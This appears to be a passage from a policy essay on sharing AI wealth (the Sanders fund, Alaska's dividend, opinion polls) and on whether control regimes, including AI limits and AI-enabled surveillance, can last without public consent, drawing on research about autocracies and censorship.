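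President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, though Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out". Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would go much further, imposing a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Newsday, 2026). It would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million (Fortune, 2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend.

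A 5% dividend on $7 trillion would yield $350 billion, but big technology companies usually pay out much less than 5% of their value. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as struggling to make a profit. The fund could sell shares to make the payments, but it would then own less each year.

A tax on replacing workers would link the payment more directly to the harm, but it is hard to tell who has been replaced. A bank that lays off 500 clerks and buys software is an easy case, but a new bank that never hires clerks has replaced nobody. Older firms would have a reason to describe their layoffs as ordinary restructuring, so the tax office would have to rely on evidence that employers control. Broader taxes on profits are harder to avoid in this way, though they also fall on companies that haven't cut jobs.

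Payments to communities near data centres are the least speculative proposal because some towns already get them, mostly as tax revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has used the revenue to lower the tax rate on homes. But residents still wanted a say, and in 2025, after years of complaints about noise and power lines, the county began requiring a vote by its elected board before developers could build data centres.

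In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to cover the full cost of supplying its data centres, and not to ask towns for property tax cuts. These promises are useful because they address the complaint about bills that drives much of the opposition, but a town would still be wise to put them in a contract.

### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Supporters of an AI fund often point to Alaska, where nearly every resident gets an equal share of the earnings from oil money. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings, but it can't spend the principal unless voters change the constitution again. Since 1982 it has used some of the earnings to pay a yearly dividend. Recent dividends have mostly been between $1,000 and $2,000.

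The dividend is popular. In 1999 about 83% of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on the state government. But popularity didn't fully protect it, because Alaskans had put the savings in the constitution and left the payments to politicians. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, and residents got $1,022 instead of more than $2,000. The state's supreme court upheld the veto.

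An AI fund would start in a weaker position than Alaska's. Alaska owned the land the oil came from, so it could collect royalties without taking shares from investors, and nobody could move the oil field to another state. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are too different from the industries behind Alaska's and Norway's funds for the comparison to work. Sanders thinks the public already has a claim on AI because it "was not created out of thin air" (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, press release from his office). That may be a good moral argument, but a royalty that a company agreed to before drilling is much easier to defend in court than a tax on half its shares.

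A dividend also gives people a stake in the industry that pays for it. Alaskans who depend on the cheque have a reason to oppose limits on drilling, and Americans whose $1,000 came from AI profits would have a similar reason to oppose limits on AI. Zuckerman suggests that companies may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. If he is right, sharing the gains could make the public more willing to accept AI but less willing to support strict controls on it.

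### What people say they want

Public ownership of AI polls well. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a July survey in which 69% supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund. Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, reports a survey of 12,000 people on who should own AI and robots if they did almost all paid work. The most popular answer was that every citizen should own an equal share. Even among Trump voters, broad sharing was more popular than private ownership.

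Cash is less popular than these results suggest. When Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 Americans in March how the government should protect people from losing jobs to AI, 54% chose creating good jobs and 17% chose giving people money. *Milken-Harris Poll* (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026) found that 80% of Americans want the government to start preparing programmes for displaced workers now. Workers liked proposals such as wage insurance, free training and advance notice of layoffs. People may see a dividend as something they are owed as owners, but an income payment as a poor substitute for a job.

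Blue Rose found that more people would fund help for workers with a tax on the companies that profit most from AI (49%) than with a tax on people who have more than $50 million (27%). Blue Rose also tests campaign messages for Democrats, and some of its questions were loaded. One asked people to choose between helping workers and letting companies "profit while eliminating jobs". In that question 58% chose helping workers, which may overstate support for any real policy.

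Executives have different priorities from the public and investors. In Just Capital's *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree* (2026), 63% of the public and 67% of institutional investors and analysts said companies should reinvest AI profits in workers. Corporate leaders favoured research and development (72%) and returns to shareholders (54%). Investors may be more generous in surveys than when they vote on executives' plans. Only 17% of leaders were willing to spend more than 5% of their AI investment on displaced workers, up from 9% about six months earlier.

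Expectations differ just as much. In the Milken-Harris poll, 68% of business leaders expected to be better off in five years, compared with 27% of workers. An executive who sincerely expects everyone to gain may see little need for the binding promise that a worker who expects to lose will want.

### Can money replace a say?

Some complaints about AI aren't about money. The Tucson residents who were angry that officials had hidden Amazon's name wanted to know who was coming to their city, and paying them would not have addressed that. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone won't accept the danger for $1,000 a year. Offering such people money may even make them angrier if it seems meant to buy their silence.

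Public ownership could in principle provide both money and influence. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public's interest in the companies. According to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*, the commission would have "sweeping influence" over the AI industry and the wider economy. But citizens would have only very indirect influence over the commission. A president could also fill it with allies, which would leave ordinary Americans owning a small part of every large AI company with no say in what those companies built.

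The companies' own offers raise a different suspicion, that they are marketing. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, sees OpenAI's plan this way and notes that it appeared as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The ideas could still be good, but as with the companies' proposals for regulation, people will find it easier to trust a plan that someone else is free to rewrite.

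Another objection is that redistribution can slow useful progress if it comes too early. Investors who expect to lose half their shares will put less money into AI, including AI that might discover medicines. The Sanders bill's threshold would make this worse. A company with sales of $199 million would keep all its stock, while one with sales of $201 million would give up half, so a growing company would have a strong reason to stay just below the threshold or move abroad.

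Slower growth could also leave the public with less. A company that grows by 20% a year for ten years ends up about 6.2 times as large, compared with 4 times at 15%. If the public's taking half the shares caused that difference, a third of the faster-growing company would have been worth about as much to the public. Nobody knows how large the real effect would be. People who want AI development to slow down for safety may not see slower growth as a drawback.

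Waiting is also risky, because companies that have become very rich and powerful will find it easier to refuse to share their gains. Alaska avoided this problem by creating its fund a year before oil began to flow through the trans-Alaska pipeline. A government could similarly pass a law now that takes a share only of extremely large AI profits, which would do little to discourage investment today. But people would have to trust for years that payments they had never received would come, as the French would have had to trust in their rebate.

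## Can control last without consent?

Governments have often kept control of people who did not trust them. The political scientist Adam Przeworski recalls in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022) that most people in Communist Poland opposed the regime, but none believed it could fall, because the Soviet army would not allow it. The regime lasted more than forty years. Cases like this are the best evidence against link 4, the claim that a control regime weakens, changes or falls once it loses willing compliance.

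### When people see no alternative

Przeworski thinks a regime's survival depends less on whether people believe it has a right to rule than on whether they have an organised alternative. Gerschewski, in *Legitimacy in Autocracies*, quotes his remark that "isolated individuals do not shake political orders". A million people who privately despise their government pose little danger to it if they have no rival party, union or army to join.

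Poland later got an organised alternative in Solidarity, an independent trade union founded in 1980 that soon had about ten million members in a country of 36 million. This was an unusually clear sign that the regime had lost legitimacy. The government imposed martial law in December 1981, banned the union and stayed in power for almost eight more years. It fell in 1989, after the Soviet Union had made clear that it would no longer send troops. Losing legitimacy didn't bring the regime down while it had enough force behind it, but it helps to explain why the regime fell so quickly once that force was gone.

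An early paper by Przeworski, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, explains how a regime can break down from within. Suppose that ten generals rule a country and that any four of them could force a change. A general who moves against the regime with only one ally will probably end up in prison, but one who stays loyal while four others move will be on the losing side. Each general therefore watches the others for signs of what they will do. Their expectations may change within a week, even if their interests have been the same for years.

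The process can start with anything that makes a move by others seem likely, such as a dying leader, an approaching economic crisis or foreign pressure. Lost legitimacy can also start it, but only if it is visible, as when huge numbers of people refuse to obey, because the generals can't react to disapproval that people keep private.

Only about one in eight breakdowns of authoritarian regimes results from mass protest, according to figures that Przeworski cites. He adds that protests and splits among rulers often cause each other, so the influence of protest may be larger than this figure suggests. Most struggles for power in dictatorships don't involve the public. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke the official rules or conventions, and that almost half involved the military. Often one autocrat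 replaced another and the regime survived.

By Przeworski's argument, an unpopular technology rule is much less secure in a democracy, because voters there always have an organised alternative. An opposition party can promise to repeal the rule, and the government can drop it without anyone going to prison. International rules are different. Resentful members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty have stayed partly because they have nothing better to join.

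### Does legitimacy explain obedience?

A more radical objection is that legitimacy doesn't explain anything. Marquez (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, argues that when social scientists say people obey because an authority is legitimate, they are combining several often inconsistent explanations. He thinks they should drop the word and describe each mechanism separately.

Three AI companies might all register their largest training runs for different reasons. One fears a fine. Another registers because its customers and insurers expect it, and would stop if other companies did. The third thinks the regulator has a right to know. The first is responding to coercion, the second to coordination, which means doing what others do because it benefits from matching them, and the third to legitimacy. If we said legitimacy explained all three, we would be wrong about the first two and would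 not know what might make them stop.

This is a good objection to loose uses of the word, but it is weaker against perceived legitimacy, which researchers can measure separately from fear. However, the police surveys found only a weak connection between perceived legitimacy and compliance. Legitimacy may explain little obedience beyond what coercion and coordination already explain, at least where the authority only needs people to follow simple rules.

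### Three ways to stay in power

Johannes Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, argues that legitimacy still matters but that it is only one of three things that keep an autocracy in place. Each of them deals with a different threat:

| Pillar | Whom it is aimed at | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimation | Ordinary citizens | Ideology, nationalism, religion, or good economic results |
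| Repression | Opponents | Anything from surveillance and lost job opportunities to imprisonment and violence |
| Co-optation | Powerful people, such as generals and business leaders | Jobs, contracts, seats in parliament and corrupt payments |

The pillars can support one another. If a government gives a popular general a good job, the opposition loses a possible leader and the government needs less repression. Gerschewski thinks repression alone takes too many resources to last, and quotes a saying attributed to the French diplomat Talleyrand that you can do anything with bayonets except sit on them.

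His evidence for the first pillar is thin, and in 2013 he himself called it anecdotal. One of his examples is East Germany, where people became disenchanted as the gap widened between what the government promised and how they lived. He also uses "legitimation" broadly enough to include passive obedience and support that people give in return for economic growth. A citizen who tolerates the government because wages are rising may not believe it has any right to rule. When other researchers tested the model on autocracies that hold competitive elections, it explained little about which of them survived, although critics disputed how the test had measured the pillars.

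Some regimes hardly need their citizens to believe in them. In *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, Gerschewski distinguishes autocracies that mobilise their citizens behind an ideology from those that prefer them to ignore politics. The second kind can last a long time if people stay busy with their own lives.

How long an autocracy lasts depends heavily on how its rulers treat one another. The political scientist Barbara Geddes calculated in 1999 that military regimes had lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and one-party regimes about 23. These averages covered only regimes that had already ended, so they left out some of the most durable. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years, and China's has now ruled for longer.

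*Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) suggests why parties help autocracies last. A dictator can promise to share power with allies but can usually break the promise later, so the allies have a reason to overthrow the dictator first. The promise is easier to believe if a party controls who gets the important jobs. Long-lived autocracies therefore do rely on a kind of consent, but it may be the consent of only a few thousand people.

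### Censorship that people don't try to escape

Much of this evidence concerns whole governments. China's internet censorship is more relevant to technology, because it has restricted what people can do online for more than two decades. To test what keeps it working, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them a free tool for getting round the censorship.

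Almost half of the students who were offered the tool didn't use it. Of those who did, very few read foreign news sites that the government had blocked. They mostly weren't interested, so the government didn't need force, or their belief in its right to censor, to keep them away.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news for four months, with quizzes that offered small prizes. These students kept reading it after the prizes stopped. They became more critical of the government and more pessimistic about China's economy. So habit can sustain a control regime for a long time with little effort, but the students' lack of interest was not agreement, and it ended after a few months of reading foreign news.

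### Why quiet regimes can fall suddenly

Unpopular regimes can seem stable and then fall unexpectedly. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) points out that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall in 1979. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, was surprised. In a survey of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, 76% said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

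Kuran's explanation is that people hide their opinions when it is dangerous to express them. In a simplified form, a person protests if

e > c(n)

Here e is how much the person hates pretending to support the regime, and c(n) is the expected harm to them from protesting when n other people are already protesting. This harm falls as n rises, because the police can't arrest everybody. So each person has a threshold, the number of protesters they need to see before joining.

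He later illustrated this with a society of ten people. Suppose that their thresholds are those in the first row of the table:

| Society | Thresholds of the ten people | How many protest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| A, after the second person's threshold falls to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
| B | 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| B, after the same change | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 2 |

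In society A, the first person protests whatever anyone else does. The second and third people would join if they saw two protesters, but they see only one, so no one else joins.

Now suppose that a policeman humiliates the second person, whose threshold falls from 2 to 1. This person joins, and two protesters are enough to bring in the third. Three bring in the fourth, and so on, until a change in only one person's opinion has turned a lone protest into a revolution of nine people. The tenth supports the government no matter what.

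Society B differs from A only in that its third person has a threshold of 3 instead of 2. When a policeman humiliates the second person in B, only two people protest. Beforehand, an outsider would have seen one protester in each society and couldn't have told the societies apart. A pollster wouldn't have done much better, because people who are afraid to protest may also be afraid to answer honestly.

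Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* applies the argument to the Arab uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010. A vegetable seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after an encounter with the police, and within months several rulers with decades in power had fallen or promised to step down.

Kuran's theory weakens the case against link 4, because decades of quiet don't prove that a regime is secure. But it doesn't prove link 4 either. A theory that predicts surprises is hard to test, since an unpopular regime that survives can always be described as one that hasn't fallen yet. People's thresholds also depend on the threat of force, not just on how much they hate the regime. The news that Soviet troops would stay in their barracks lowered c(n) for everyone in Eastern Europe at once.

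### Who would refuse the order?

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out repression. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and around 180,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Any of them could do the job badly or stop. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass.

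Refusing an order doesn't always stop it. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His troops went in under another commander, and a court sent him to prison. But a government that has to replace a general can't be sure how many others will refuse. That uncertainty restrains it, because an order to shoot can reveal that the army won't obey.

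AI could remove much of this restraint. Software can watch cameras and read messages, work that would once have required thousands of officers, without the risk that some will refuse orders because they have relatives among the protesters. If armed drones could also replace soldiers, a ruler might need the loyalty of only a small group of technicians.

The best evidence on how AI affects unrest comes from China. A 2023 study by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. The contracts showed where and when local authorities had bought facial recognition. Purchases rose significantly in the three months after unrest in an area.

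It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which local governments cannot control. Weather that normally encouraged protest had less effect in areas that had bought more facial recognition.

This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the cameras suppressed protest. The same areas may have strengthened their police in other ways. The records of unrest came from news reports, so better censorship could also have made protests seem rarer than they were. And fewer protests don't mean that people were happier with the government. Cameras probably add the most risk for the first few people in the street, who are the easiest to identify. In Kuran's terms, if enough of them stay at home, nobody else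 reaches their threshold for joining.

The study also found that companies produced about 49% more software, including software for commercial customers, in the two years after winning a government contract. Unlike most forms of repression, which damage the economy that funds them, this one may help it and so be easier to sustain.

Democracies could also automate the enforcement of limits on AI, for example with chips that report how much computing a company is doing. Automation would make such limits easier to maintain if people turned against them, whether or not they had good reasons.

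### Can a distrusted system be stable?

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, use a mathematical model to study when public trust recovers from a scandal. They consider AI systems that governments use to make decisions, such as whether someone gets welfare payments. In their model, each person's trust depends on what other people think, that person's original opinion, and recent controversies. Controversy depends on how well people remember earlier scandals, how readily one scandal leads to another, and trust.

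Suppose that a welfare agency's software wrongly cuts off a few hundred families. If we leave out the usually small effect of trust on controversy, the extra controversy is multiplied each period by

k = γ + β

Here γ is the share of past controversy that people still remember, and β is how much new controversy each unit of controversy creates. If k is below 1, the scandal eventually dies down and trust returns to its usual level. If k is above 1, the scandal keeps growing. For three made-up agencies, the results would be:

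| Agency | Usual level of trust | k | Extra controversy left after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Low | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| Y | High | 0.9 | 35% |
| Z | High | 1.05 | 163% |

The formula for k does not include people's initial level of trust. A low-trust system can therefore be stable, because people expect little of it and soon forget each scandal, while a high-trust system can be fragile if its scandals reinforce one another. In the simulations, which had only five or ten people, systems became unstable when γ + β reached about 1.

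Lai and colleagues have not fitted the model to data, so it shows what could happen but not how often. Some of its assumptions are also debatable. For example, it assumes that more trust leads to more controversy, on the theory that people pay more attention when a system they rely on goes wrong. Lai and colleagues describe this as a modelling choice.

The model also leaves out the kind of collapse that Kuran describes. Its equations are linear, so the effects of a scandal ten times as large follow the same path on a larger scale, and no single scandal can make a stable system unstable. In society A, one humiliation did. The model doesn't include laws, penalties or disobedience either, so it can show that trust may settle at a low level, but not whether a control regime would still work there.

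### What rulers would still need

Even a government with excellent surveillance needs experts, and it can get a surprising amount out of them by force. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed one of his country's best bombers of the Second World War while a prisoner. But the Soviet government knew roughly what it wanted and could see whether the aircraft flew. A regulator can't judge an AI company's safety tests so easily. AI could eventually do the testing too, but somebody would then have to check the AI.

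Rulers also need accurate information, and fear makes it scarce. The political scientist Eddie Yang has studied AI systems that learn what to censor from Chinese social media posts. They perform worse after heavier censorship and repression, because frightened people write less of what they think and the systems have less to learn from. Their performance falls further in a crisis, when people suddenly speak openly. This suggests a government could be poorly informed about what people think just when it most needs to know. The systems improved when they also learned from what people wrote in freer countries, so the problem may not be permanent.

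Other states can also refuse to help. Few countries can make advanced chips, so most governments that want automated control will depend on foreign suppliers, who may stop selling or maintaining the equipment. This check is weaker against countries that make their own chips, and some suppliers will sell to anyone.

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help with repression, which would partly make up for the loss of soldiers and officials who might have refused. But a ruler who controlled such a system could use another or retrain it to comply, whereas General Xu's superiors could remove him but not make him change his mind.

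### Lasting control and rightful control

A control regime can last without having a right to exist. Lai and colleagues warn that trust can recover after a scandal because people have given up complaining, even though nobody has corrected the injustice. In a country with effective surveillance, the streets would be quiet whether people consented to the regime or had given up complaining about it.

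Popular support doesn't settle the moral question either. Przeworski once wrote that dictators are dictators because they can't win elections, but he has since taken this back because some probably had widespread support. He notes that many people backed Stalin's purges in the 1930s and an antisemitic campaign in Poland in 1968. Their approval may have made the persecution easier to carry out, but it didn't make the persecution right.

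A limit on AI that saved millions of lives might be morally justified even if most people resented it and only inspectors and automated monitoring kept it in place. But its defenders would have to be right about the danger, and if they were wrong, a limit that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would be much harder to remove. When the Polish government was wrong about what its people wanted, strikers could shut down the shipyards, and the government would have had less reason to listen if it could have run the shipyards without them.
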